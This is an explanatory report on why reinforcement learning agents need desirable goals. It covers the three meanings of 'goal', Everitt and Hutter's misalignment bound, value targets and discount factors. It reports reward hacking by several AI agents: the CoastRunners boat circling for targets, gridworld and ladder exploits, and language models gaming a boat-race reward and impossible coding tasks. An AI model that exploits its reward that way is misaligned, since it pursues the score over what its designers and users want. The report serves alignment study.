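# Why reinforcement learning agents must optimise a desirable goal to be robustly beneficial

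## How a reinforcement learning agent gets its goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The field first focused on control problems and games, and developers now also use it to train the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The programmer writes a rule for assigning reward rather than a list of the right actions. Training then searches for a way of acting that earns a lot of reward, which may or may not help anyone. A common argument in AI safety holds that such a program can be relied on to do good only if it optimises a goal that people want achieved. Judging this argument requires care with the word "goal", which researchers use for three different things.

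### A boat that can race or circle

A simulated boat on a race course earns points by hitting targets along the way. In a lagoon off to one side, three targets reappear shortly after each hit. The boat can head for the finish line or keep circling in the lagoon.

The *agent* is the program that steers the boat. The *environment* is everything the agent deals with, including the water, the other boats and the targets. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, which includes where every boat is and how fast it is moving. The agent takes an *action*, such as turning left, and a new state follows. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. In most modern systems, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step,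 such as one point for a target and ten for crossing the line.

An agent that cared only about the next point would be of little use, so the quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, writes it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *value function* gives the expected return from a given state if the agent follows a given policy from then on.

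In an example with invented numbers, the boat is at the mouth of the lagoon with 60 steps left. The finish line is ten steps away with no targets in between, and crossing it ends the episode (one run of the game). A circuit of the lagoon takes six steps and hits three targets. With γ set to 1, racing returns 10 points and circling returns 30, so the same state has a value of 10 under the racing policy and 30 under the circling policy. The *optimal* policy is by definition the one with the highest expected return, so the optimal boat circles.

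OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark. Their agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing its turns to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

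According to OpenAI, the agent scored more by looping than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way, so it had not failed to learn. As DeepMind (2020) explains, the points for hitting targets had made going in circles the optimal policy, so a better learning algorithm would probably only have learned to circle in the lagoon sooner.

### The training loop

A program that starts out steering at random learns through training to steer into the lagoon. REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, repeats a short cycle. The agent plays an episode with its current policy while the algorithm records each state, action and reward. For each action, the algorithm adds up the reward that came afterwards, which is called the return. It then adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions followed by a high return become more likely in those states, and actions followed by a low return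 become less likely. The agent then plays another episode with the slightly changed policy.

In symbols, and with γ = 1, the adjustment for an action a in state s is

θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇log π(a | s)

θ stands for the parameters and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to the action. The last term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The step size η keeps each change small. The baseline b is a typical return for that state, and subtracting it means that only better-than-usual results push an action's probability up.

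Suppose the boat's policy at the lagoon mouth has a single parameter, initially set so that racing and circling are equally likely. The agent tries each once and gets 10 points for racing and 30 for circling, so a sensible baseline is 20. Circling scored 10 above this and racing 10 below. With η at 0.01, and a standard logistic curve turning the parameter into a probability, these two episodes raise the chance of circling from 50 to about 52.5 percent. A few hundred more episodes make it close to certain. The calculation uses only an action, a probability and a count of points, so the designer's wish for a fast finish could affect it only through the points.

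What the agent learns also depends on what it happens to try. If the boat never turned into the lagoon, no return from the lagoon would enter the policy update, and the boat might learn to race as intended. Because an agent learns only from what it tries, designers build in some exploration, for instance by having the agent occasionally take a random action. Exploration lets the agent find good strategies nobody thought of, but also unintended ones, such as turning into the lagoon.

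A toy version of the boat race shows that an agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when it scores no better than the right one. In CoastRunners, the wrong behaviour scored higher. The toy version comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, and *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gives its numbers. The boat moves on a five-by-five grid, around a track with four arrow tiles that point clockwise. The boat loses 1 point for every step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction. A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, which nets 4 points. Stepping on and off a single arrow tile for eight steps also nets 4 points, although the boat isn't racing. An agent trained on this reward alone discovers this back-and-forth movement by itself, and the researchers had to train on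 a separate measure of real progress to get boats that raced.

### Learning values, or planning ahead

REINFORCE changes the policy directly. Other methods learn values from experience and read the policy off them. The best known, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and does as well as it can afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

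Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The agent then mostly takes whichever action has the highest estimate. The updates spread the points for hitting a target backwards, first raising the value of the state just before it, then the state before that, until turning into the lagoon has a higher estimate than heading for the finish line.

A model-based agent, by contrast, has or learns a model of the world that predicts the next state and reward for each action, and uses it to compare possible courses of action before it moves. Murphy's practical reason for using a model is that agents without one may need a very large number of real interactions to find a good policy, which is a problem when each interaction costs money.

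A planner whose model included reappearing targets could work out the lagoon loop without ever having driven it, whereas a value learner has to come across the loop first. The planner also uses a reward function, or a learned prediction of one, whenever it chooses an action, so replacing that function would make it pursue a different goal with the same model of the world. A policy trained by REINFORCE has no such part to replace. Reward affected it only by changing its parameters, so the boat will keep circling even if the score is switched off after training. Many real systems mix these approaches, which makes it less obvious where in the system to look for the goal.

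### The same loop for language models

Developers first pre-train a large language model to predict how passages from an enormous corpus continue. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, and the terms used for the boat apply with little change. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. An action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The reward often arrives only once, when the answer is complete.

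That reward usually comes from one of two sources. For open-ended work such as summaries or poems, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. The reward model's score is then used as the reward. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check. A script compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right output in particular cases. An answer gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

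Murphy's example of training on automatic checks is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often about eight. The algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, each pass gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update then makes every token in the successful answers more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely. This is the same loop that trained the boat, with the group average as the baseline.

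A language model is more like a typical reinforcement learning agent when it works as an agent that runs code, searches the web or holds a long dialogue. It then acts on something outside itself, often cannot predict the result, and may wait many steps for a reward. Some of its actions may be irreversible. Training language models with reinforcement learning is now common. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, includes training from human feedback and training for reasoning among the field's standard topics, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that most state-of-the-art AI systems use reinforcement learning.

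The boat's policy began as random numbers, so all its behaviour comes from the reward and the environment it trained in. A language model, by contrast, has already learned a great deal in pre-training. When DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to check and revise its own reasoning, some observers thought reinforcement had created the habit. But Murphy says the general view is that the base model had already seen such reasoning in its training text, and reinforcement amplified it.

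### Three meanings of "goal"

Ask what the goal of the CoastRunners agent was, and there are at least three defensible answers.

The *intended goal* is what the designer wants to happen. For the boat, that was a fast finish and presumably many things nobody thought to mention, such as not catching fire. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the designer's preferences as a reward function that scores outcomes as the designer would. This intended reward is a useful idealisation. The preferences are complex and hard to state exactly, so in practice the agent optimises a proxy reward that only approximates them.

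The *specified goal* is a high return, as defined by the proxy reward function and the discount factor γ. The definition includes γ because changing it can make the same rewards favour different behaviour. Unlike the intended goal, the specified goal is stored in a computer, and anyone with access can calculate it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* makes the gap between the two goals measurable by giving each environment a second score, hidden from the agent, that represents what the designer wants. A gap can also arise when the reward function is learned. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function rewarded states close to success, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

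The *learned goal* is what the trained policy pursues when it acts. Nobody writes it down, and the evidence for it is mostly behaviour. Calling it a goal means claiming that we can predict the policy's behaviour better by treating the policy as aimed at something than by treating it as aimless. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports a definition from 2022 that uses roughly this test.

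The learned goal is the one people most often forget to distinguish, because during training it can look just like the specified goal. Suppose the boat trains only on courses where every target lies on the racing line. A policy that steers for targets may then earn the same return as one that steers for the finish, and the designer can't tell from the training record which policy they have. They could find out by testing it on a new course with targets in a lagoon off the racing line.

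Language models provide some evidence that reward alone does not determine what a policy does. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested several models on the gridworld boat race without training them on it. GPT-5-mini averaged 12.66 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed its laps of the circuit and scored 48.42, close to the maximum. Both faced the same visible reward, so the difference must come from the models themselves, though we can't tell from the scores alone whether they differed in aim or in skill.

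The influential "reward hypothesis" makes it easy to confuse the intended goal, the reward function and the goal the trained policy pursues. According to this hypothesis, which Murphy quotes from the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If that is true, some reward function captures the intended goal. It doesn't follow that anyone has written that function, much less that a policy trained on it would keep pursuing the intended goal outside training.

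Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided the subject in nearly the same way in 2018, in the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Analytics India Magazine summarises their scheme as an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour). The revealed specification is not quite the same as the learned goal, because the same behaviour on one course can fit several learned goals.

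The two gaps have standard names. *Reward misspecification* is a difference between the intended reward and the proxy reward. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one rewarded in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats them as separate ways for an agent to go wrong, and they need separate fixes. CoastRunners was a case of misspecification because, as far as anyone could tell from the outside, the policy pursued the score it had trained on. If OpenAI had rewritten the score to reward only a fast finish, the specified goal would have been much closer to the intended one. Someone would still have had to test the retrained policy on an unfamiliar course to find out what goal it had learned.

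## The argument that the optimised goal must be desirable

An agent can do good while optimising a goal that nobody wants for its own sake. If every target on a course lies along the racing line, a boat trained to hit targets will also tend to race well. Its usefulness depends on where the targets are and on how good it is at finding them, and both can change. The argument for a desirable goal has three premises and a conclusion:

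1. Training selects policies for their return, whether or not a high return benefits anyone.
2. The more capable an agent is, the closer it comes to the highest return available, and the more kinds of situation it can do this in.
3. Where high return and people's wishes come apart, extra capability goes into return.
4. So an agent's benefit to people is robust only if high return coincides with what people want.

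Benefit is *robust* if it lasts when the agent becomes more capable or its circumstances change. A goal is *desirable* if the relevant people want the achievable outcomes that score best on it. A reward function can meet this definition without matching people's wishes in every case. For example, one point per target is a poor measure of success in a race, but it does no harm on a course where the highest-scoring route is also the fastest.

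### Why capability matters

The premise about training holds because, in the training loop, the designer's wishes can affect the policy only through the reward. Goal misgeneralisation makes a good outcome even less reliable.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) formalises the premise about capability. In its model, researchers train a powerful agent, which develops its own value function g, and they deploy the agent if g passes their test. As the agent's optimising power k grows, the probability distribution over outcomes concentrates increasingly on the states that g ranks highly.

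One simple rule with this property multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(kg), where k is the optimising power and g is the outcome's score under the value function, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a boat can either race, which its value function scores at 1, or circle in the lagoon, which it scores at 2. With no optimising power (k = 0), the boat circles 1 percent of the time. At k = 5 it circles about 60 percent of the time, and at k = 10 more than 99 percent. The boat's values are the same throughout, but someone who had watched it only at k = 0 would have concluded that its goal was to race and that the circling was a rare fault.

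Critics have most reason to dispute the premise that extra capability goes into increasing return. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) expected higher performance to make surprising, unintended behaviour more likely. But they also thought it could lead to better-aligned behaviour, because a more competent agent is better at avoiding unsafe states. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), which analyses how much freedom a designer should give an AI system, includes a case in which bias falls as capability grows, and another in which a very powerful system is aligned but an intermediate one is quite biased. Both cases are modelling assumptions that the paper presents as possibilities.

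*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. Derek Parfit and Peter Singer hoped instead that moral insight might come with the ability to reason. For a reinforcement learning agent, skill at avoiding unsafe states improves safety only if those states reduce its return. The CoastRunners boat kept catching fire and still outscored human players, so a more skilful boat would have had reason to avoid fires only to the extent that they lowered its score.

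Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the stronger claim that misaligned AI systems would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe. His point that misalignment comes in degrees also bears on the weaker claim about robust benefit. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would, strictly speaking, have an undesirable goal, but nobody would expect a disaster. This is a fair point about small errors in what an agent pursues. Small errors in how designers build the reward are more worrying, because *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves for one constructed example that even a slight confusion of means and ends can produce severe misalignment.

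Thorstad also argues that capable models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. So the model knew what people would object to. But we can't infer from its answer how a policy would behave after long training on a reward for cures alone, because knowing what people want raises an agent's return only when the reward depends on what they want.

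Thorstad's explanation of why he wouldn't rob a bank fits the argument fairly well. Money would help with many of his goals, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The content of his goals restrains him, and he would presumably be no safer if he were merely better at getting money.

### A lower bound on usefulness

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) formalises part of this reasoning. It compares two utility functions, which are rules that score a whole course of events. The agent optimises its own utility, U, which for a standard reinforcement learning agent is the discounted return. The human's utility, H, scores events by the designer's preferences.

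The human's utility depends on what really happens, whereas U depends only on the agent's actions and observations. To make the two comparable, Everitt and Hutter define H as the human's expected utility given everything the agent has done and observed. Averaging H over all possible histories gives the human's overall expected utility, so the conversion loses nothing that matters for the result.

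They define *misalignment* as the expected size of the difference:

misalignment = E[ |H − U| ]

The expectation runs over the histories that would follow in the real environment if the agent started with its actual policy. Their Proposition 4 is then

E[H] ≥ E[U] − E[ |H − U| ]

The left-hand side is the agent's *true value*, or how much good the human can expect from it. E[U], on the right, measures how well the agent does by its own standard, which Everitt and Hutter treat as its intelligence in that environment. The last term is the misalignment.

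For any history, H = U + (H − U). The difference H − U is at least −|H − U|, so H ≥ U − |H − U|. Taking the expectation of both sides proves the proposition.

Suppose two agents each achieve an expected utility of 3 by their own standards. The first has a misalignment of 0.5, so its true value is at least 2.5. The second has a misalignment of 4, so the bound guarantees only that its true value is at least −1. Although both agents pursue their own goals equally well, only the first is guaranteed to benefit the human.

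These numbers are meaningful only if the two utilities are on comparable scales. Doubling every reward in a game leaves the best policy unchanged but doubles U and changes the gap between U and H. Everitt and Hutter therefore shift and rescale both functions to have mean 0 and variance 1. A true value of 2.5 is then 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of the human's utility function. The averages used for rescaling must be taken over some reference mix of policies, because under the agent's own policy both expected utilities would be 0 and the bound would be useless.

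The report carries a note that it has been superseded by *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which splits the problem of getting an intended task done into designing an agent that is good at optimising reward and constructing a process that gives it suitable rewards. These two jobs correspond roughly to the two terms on the right of the 2018 inequality, whose short proof still holds even though the report has been superseded.

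### What the bound leaves open

The proposition shows that high competence and low misalignment together are sufficient for usefulness, but not that they are necessary. The same reasoning also gives an upper limit on H, which can't exceed U + |H − U|. An agent with a utility of 3 and a misalignment of 4 therefore has a true value between −1 and 7, so it could be harmful or extremely useful.

Everitt and Hutter accept that an unintelligent, misaligned agent can still do useful things, and they thought most AI systems of 2018 were of this kind. Designers gave these systems rough reward functions that would have served people badly if optimised to the extreme, but the systems had limited intelligence and were physically restricted. For highly intelligent agents, Everitt and Hutter expected true value to fall rapidly as misalignment grew. This expectation rests on the premises about capability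 and is not part of the proof.

Even for a perfect optimiser, the gap between the reward and the designer's utility doesn't have to be small. Suppose a designer wants clean wins and also cares a great deal about the winning margin. A reward of 1 for any clean win and 0 for anything else ignores the margin, so it differs considerably from the designer's utility and the measured misalignment may be large. The best policy still wins cleanly. The argument's conclusion is therefore about what high return leads to, and doesn't require the two functions to agree on every history.

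The gap also depends on the agent's present policy. A boat that hasn't found the lagoon might have an expected utility of 1 and a misalignment of 0.2, so the bound guarantees a true value of at least 0.8. After more training it finds the lagoon, and its own expected utility rises to 3. Its misalignment rises to 4, because it now spends its time in situations where the score differs from what the designer wants. The guarantee falls to −1, even though the reward function and the designer's wishes haven't changed.

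For a guarantee to hold after further training, the gap between a policy's expected U and its true value to the human must be small for every policy the agent might come to have. Suppose the gap is never more than ε. Let P be the policy with the highest expected U, and let Q be the policy the human would most like. P's true value is at least its expected U minus ε, P's expected U is at least Q's, and Q's expected U is at least its true value minus ε. So optimising U loses the human at most 2ε compared with the best possible policy. This bound on the gap is hard to establish in practice because nobody can observe the behaviour of policies that training hasn't yet produced.

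It isn't always obvious what counts as a change of policy. Everitt and Hutter's definition fixes the agent's initial policy and lets the model of the environment predict later changes to it. Rohin Shah, who summarised their report for the Alignment Newsletter, worried that guarantees of this kind depend heavily on how one models the situation. For example, when he wakes up refreshed and better able to do intellectual work, one could say that his policy has changed, or that it is the same policy with how rested he is as an input.

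Some experimental evidence suggests that good behaviour can persist when training rewards it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two OpenAI models with the same amount of computation. They trained one on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data and the other on the same data with 5 percent replaced by realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They then ran both models on 53 evaluations that others had built independently of the new data.

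The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three regressions were statistically significant. In a stricter test, the replacement data covered only health, and the resulting model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

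The model trained on the full range of traits also held up better when the researchers prompted it towards harmful behaviour or trained it further on bad medical advice. The researchers say more work is needed to isolate the causes. The results support the idea that rewarding desirable behaviour makes benefit less dependent on circumstances. The results don't show whether the benefit would survive a large increase in capability, because the experiment compared models given equal amounts of training.

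### Why optimise a reward at all

Skalse (2025), in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, argues that reward optimisation is the only way of specifying goals that is not inherently limited by what we already know how to do. Developers might prefer to train a system to imitate good human behaviour, or to give it instructions, because reward optimisation is so sensitive to the choice of goal, but on Skalse's account both alternatives have this limit.

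Skalse uses chess as an example. A program that learns only from the games of strong players can play well, and may even become slightly better than any of them by combining the best play of many people. But to invent new strategies and entirely outclass human players, a program needs something like reward maximisation, together with a search or learning algorithm that can look for moves no human has made. Skalse expects the same to hold elsewhere. He thinks people will at some point give an AI system a reward function, or something very similar, and tell it to optimise that function in a large and open-ended domain.

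Leike and colleagues argue that teaching by demonstration requires a person to know roughly how to do the task well, and doesn't usually lead to strongly superhuman performance. Someone who judges results only needs to recognise a good outcome, which their proposal assumes is easier for many tasks than producing one. Peer reviewers, for instance, can often assess a paper they couldn't have written.

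Skalse grants that the case is less clear for language models. Developers train these mainly on examples, and in early 2025 he thought that examples or prompts alone could produce results similar to those of the reward optimisation step. He also thought people mostly used these models to automate things humans already knew how to do. The case for reward is stronger when developers want a model to go beyond that. For example, a model trained on mathematics problems with automatic checks can earn reward for a solution that nobody demonstrated. Skalse's research agenda concerns how to specify goals well, but he allows that getting a trained system to adopt the specified goal may be the bigger problem.

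Reward optimisation is both valuable and risky because it can find strategies its designers didn't think of. Leike and colleagues mention move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A boat that circles in a lagoon has also found an unexpected strategy. The search doesn't distinguish a brilliant move from an exploit, because both are ways of getting a higher return. Unless the designers also restrict the search, only the choice of reward can make the agent favour one over the other.

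### Desirable to whom

So far, this report has used "what people want" to mean several different things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. The choice between them matters a lot if, for example, a man with a gambling problem asks an AI assistant to find the best odds on tonight's match.

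Suppose a man who bets every night asks an assistant to find him the best odds. An assistant aligned with his *instructions* finds them, but might choose a site that never pays out. One aligned with his *intentions* understands that he wants to be able to collect his winnings. *Revealed preferences* are those a person shows by their behaviour, so an assistant that followed this man's might place the bet without asking. *Informed preferences* are what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts, such as how much he has lost this year. An assistant that served his *interests* would try to keep him away from betting. One aligned with *values* would do what it morally ought to do, as defined by the man or his society, and so might consider whether his children need the money for rent.

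Gabriel finds problems with each narrower target. Intentions can be misinformed or malicious. Behaviour is ambiguous evidence, because many reward functions fit the same choices, and it tells us little about emergencies that people rarely face. People who have lived with deprivation may have learned to want less than they deserve. Even a fully informed, rational person may want to hurt someone. A person's real interests can also conflict with what is right, since stealing may benefit me even though I'm not entitled to steal. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these considerations. Because people reasonably disagree about morality, he thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing the principles.

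In Everitt and Hutter's inequality, each of these targets would give a different H. They allow the designer to be a person, a country or an organisation, and the guarantee applies only to the designer whose preferences H represents. A fraudster with a highly capable agent that shares his aims can expect a high true value, but his victims cannot. A goal is therefore always desirable to someone in particular, and an agent can be robustly beneficial to its owner while being robustly harmful to everyone else.

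Leike and colleagues take a narrower standard. Their *agent alignment problem* is how to create agents "that behave in accordance with the user's intentions". They set aside whose preferences should count, how to combine the preferences of different users, and when an agent should disobey. They describe their approach as neutral between ethical outlooks, provided that people can supply enough feedback. This makes the technical problem more manageable, but it also means that an agent could meet the standard perfectly while helping a user do something terrible.

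Murphy defines alignment as behaviour that satisfies one or more human preferences, but does not specify which preferences or how many people's. Developers must settle these questions when they write a reward, whether or not they discuss them. In the OpenAI experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded fifteen traits drawn from recurring concerns in alignment research, including honesty, the protection of human agency and a concern for welfare that goes beyond obeying the user. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue for a more demanding standard, *social value alignment*, in which AI systems embody principles widely endorsed by the people affected by those systems.

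The argument still has content even though people disagree about which goal is desirable. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist aim of staying within some plausible scheme of human value and avoiding unsafe outcomes from a maximalist aim of finding the best scheme. Many failures are bad by all six of his standards. For example, no one's instructions, interests or values called for the boat to go round in circles while on fire. Harder questions arise when an agent is capable enough to give some people exactly what they want.

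### Does maximising reward favour one kind of ethics?

Separating the technical problem from the moral one assumes that designers could put any values they liked into a reward, which Roff (2020) denies in *Expected Utilitarianism*. She argues that reinforcement learning brings in a crude form of act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most good. A reinforcement learning agent selects actions by how much reward will follow, much as a utilitarian judges them by how much good will. In Roff's version of the parallel, reward takes the place of pleasure. She thinks familiar objections to utilitarianism then reappear as safety problems, such as reward hacking and harmful side effects.

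Gabriel makes the more moderate claim that a reward maximiser is probably easier to align with consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results, than with theories built on rights. A right forbids treating a person in certain ways even when doing so would produce better results overall. Gabriel thinks it may be difficult to guarantee that an agent guided mainly by optimisation will respect rights. According to Gabriel and Ghazavi, engineers who start from an explicit moral theory have so far tended to prefer variants of utilitarianism, partly because it seems to suit optimisation.

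One reply is that a utilitarian maximises a particular quantity, the total welfare of everyone affected. The boat maximised points for hitting targets, which no moral theory recommends. Roff herself notes that utility can mean many things and that the design of the reward function determines which values the agent will serve. The parallel is therefore a good reason to worry about maximising, but it doesn't show that a reward maximiser must aim at pleasure or total welfare.

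Leike and colleagues supply a stronger reply, although they wrote before Roff and had a different purpose. In their construction, the agent receives a reward every few steps only if its history so far belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves acceptably. If some policy can stay within this set for certain, every optimal policy will do so. Because a history includes what the agent did as well as what happened afterwards, the set could exclude every history that contains a lie, however good the consequences.

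Subtracting a point for each lie would not make an agent follow a strict duty not to lie. An agent that could avoid five later lies by telling one now would lose 1 point instead of 5, so it would lie. Someone who believes in the strict duty would refuse. Under the reward proposed by Leike and colleagues, the first lie already puts the history outside the acceptable set, so the agent gains nothing by lying now to avoid later lies.

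Under this construction, once the agent has told a lie, all its future rewards are zero whatever it does, so it has no incentive to behave well from then on. The designer could fix this by accepting some histories in which the agent lapses and then apologises, but would then have to decide which ones. Leike and colleagues offer the construction only as proof that a suitable reward exists. They ask whether a reward model could represent this reward, whether people could teach it with a reasonable amount of feedback, and whether a real agent would come close enough to the optimal policy.

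Roff and Gabriel also discuss limiting the agent's actions or how hard it optimises, in which case the reward would not have to capture all of morality. What the reward can express depends heavily on what the designer allows it to take into account. Skalse describes the current default as a single number that depends only on the present step, with later numbers discounted. He doesn't think this is obviously the right way to express goals, and he lists alternatives, including several separate objectives and rewards that depend on the past.

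## Discounted return and the agent's time horizon

A designer who has written a reward function still has to decide how much later rewards count. In the discounted return, G = Σ γᵗrₜ, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.35 now if it is ten steps away, and about 0.00003 if it is a hundred steps away. Changing γ can change the optimal behaviour as much as changing the rewards can, though programmers often treat it as a technical setting.

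### Why designers discount

A boat that earns 1 point at every step forever has an infinite total. So does a boat that earns 1 point at every second step, so we can't use the plain sum to show that the first is doing better. With γ below 1, both totals are finite. At γ = 0.9, the first boat has a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and the second has about 5.3.

Discounting also helps learning to converge. Methods such as Q-learning build each value estimate from a later estimate multiplied by γ. Any error in the later estimate therefore shrinks each time the algorithm carries it back a step, and repeated updates settle on the right values. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) mentions this convergence guarantee and also that γ steadies training.

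Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, measured one source of the instability. They ran partly trained policies 20 times each from the same starting point, in tasks lasting up to 2,000 steps. Without discounting, the variance of the returns rose sharply with the length of the episode, but at γ = 0.99 it stayed fairly low. When returns vary this much by chance, the algorithm needs far more experience to learn which states are good.

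A last reason to discount is that the process may end. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of continuing at every step. The agent will still be running t steps from now with probability 0.9ᵗ, so its expected total reward is the same as the discounted return at γ = 0.9 in a process that never ends. Under this reading, γ is a belief about risk. Fedus and colleagues point out that it is a strong belief, because it treats the risk as constant and known. A programmer who picks γ = 0.99 because training runs smoothly probably doesn't believe that the process has a 1 percent chance of ending at each step.

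### The same rewards, different goals

The *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead still matter to the agent, is about 1/(1 − γ). That is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. If the agent receives the same reward at every step, about a third of its discounted total comes from beyond this point. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps that carry half the total weight, which gives about 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. Hutter also remarks that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

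The designer decides how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99, a robot that chooses ten actions per second has a horizon of ten seconds, while a program that makes one decision a day has a horizon of more than three months. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) notes that γ's effect depends on how we divide time into steps, and that small changes in γ matter a great deal when it is near 1. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the discounted value of a constant reward by over 10 percent.

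The boat example shows how γ can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose that circling in the lagoon now earns 1 point per step forever, and that finishing the race earns 100 points ten steps from now and nothing afterwards.

| γ | Circling, 1/(1 − γ) | Finishing, 100γ¹⁰ | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | Circle |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34.9 | Finish |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90.4 | Circle |

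At γ = 0.5, the finish line is too far away for the prize to matter. At γ = 0.9, the prize keeps about a third of its value, and most of the lagoon's endless rewards are too far in the future for their total to outweigh it. At γ = 0.99, enough of those future rewards count to outweigh the prize. Circling for a while and then finishing is never better than both alternatives, because its value falls between the two values in the table.

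The boat races only if γ is between about 0.72 and 0.989. A designer might test the boat at 0.9, see it race, and then raise γ to 0.99 so that it can handle longer courses. The longer horizon would make the boat circle again, even though the designer hasn't changed the reward function.

### Can a single discount factor express what people want?

The designer in this example could fix the problem by changing the prize. The boat would race again if the prize for finishing exceeded about 110.6 points at γ = 0.99, or 2,048 points at γ = 0.5. So whether a reward function is good depends partly on γ.

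Pitis examined whether a fixed γ is suitable for general use, for example as a model of human preferences, which he says nobody had established. He started from seven axioms about rational choice. Four are the usual axioms of expected utility theory. A fifth makes the agent indifferent between two plans that would lead to exactly the same course of events. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank its plans in the same way just before and just after it takes an action. The last axiom ensures that what happens in the extremely distant future can't dominate everything else. Together they give

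U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′)]

where U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following some given plan, and s′ is the state that comes next. This looks like the ordinary formula for discounted return, except that the discount Γ can vary with the state and the action. It can even be greater than 1 in places, as long as there is discounting in the long run. A fixed γ satisfies all seven axioms, but the axioms don't imply a fixed γ.

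Pitis's example is an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. He assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to the middle path and 50 to the high path, and he also assigns utilities to routes that change level. These preferences satisfy his axioms, but no model with one state per path and a fixed γ below 1 can represent them. For example, if we set γ = 0.9 and choose rewards that fit the other routes, staying on two of the three paths gets values of −30 and −20, which reverses the preference between them.

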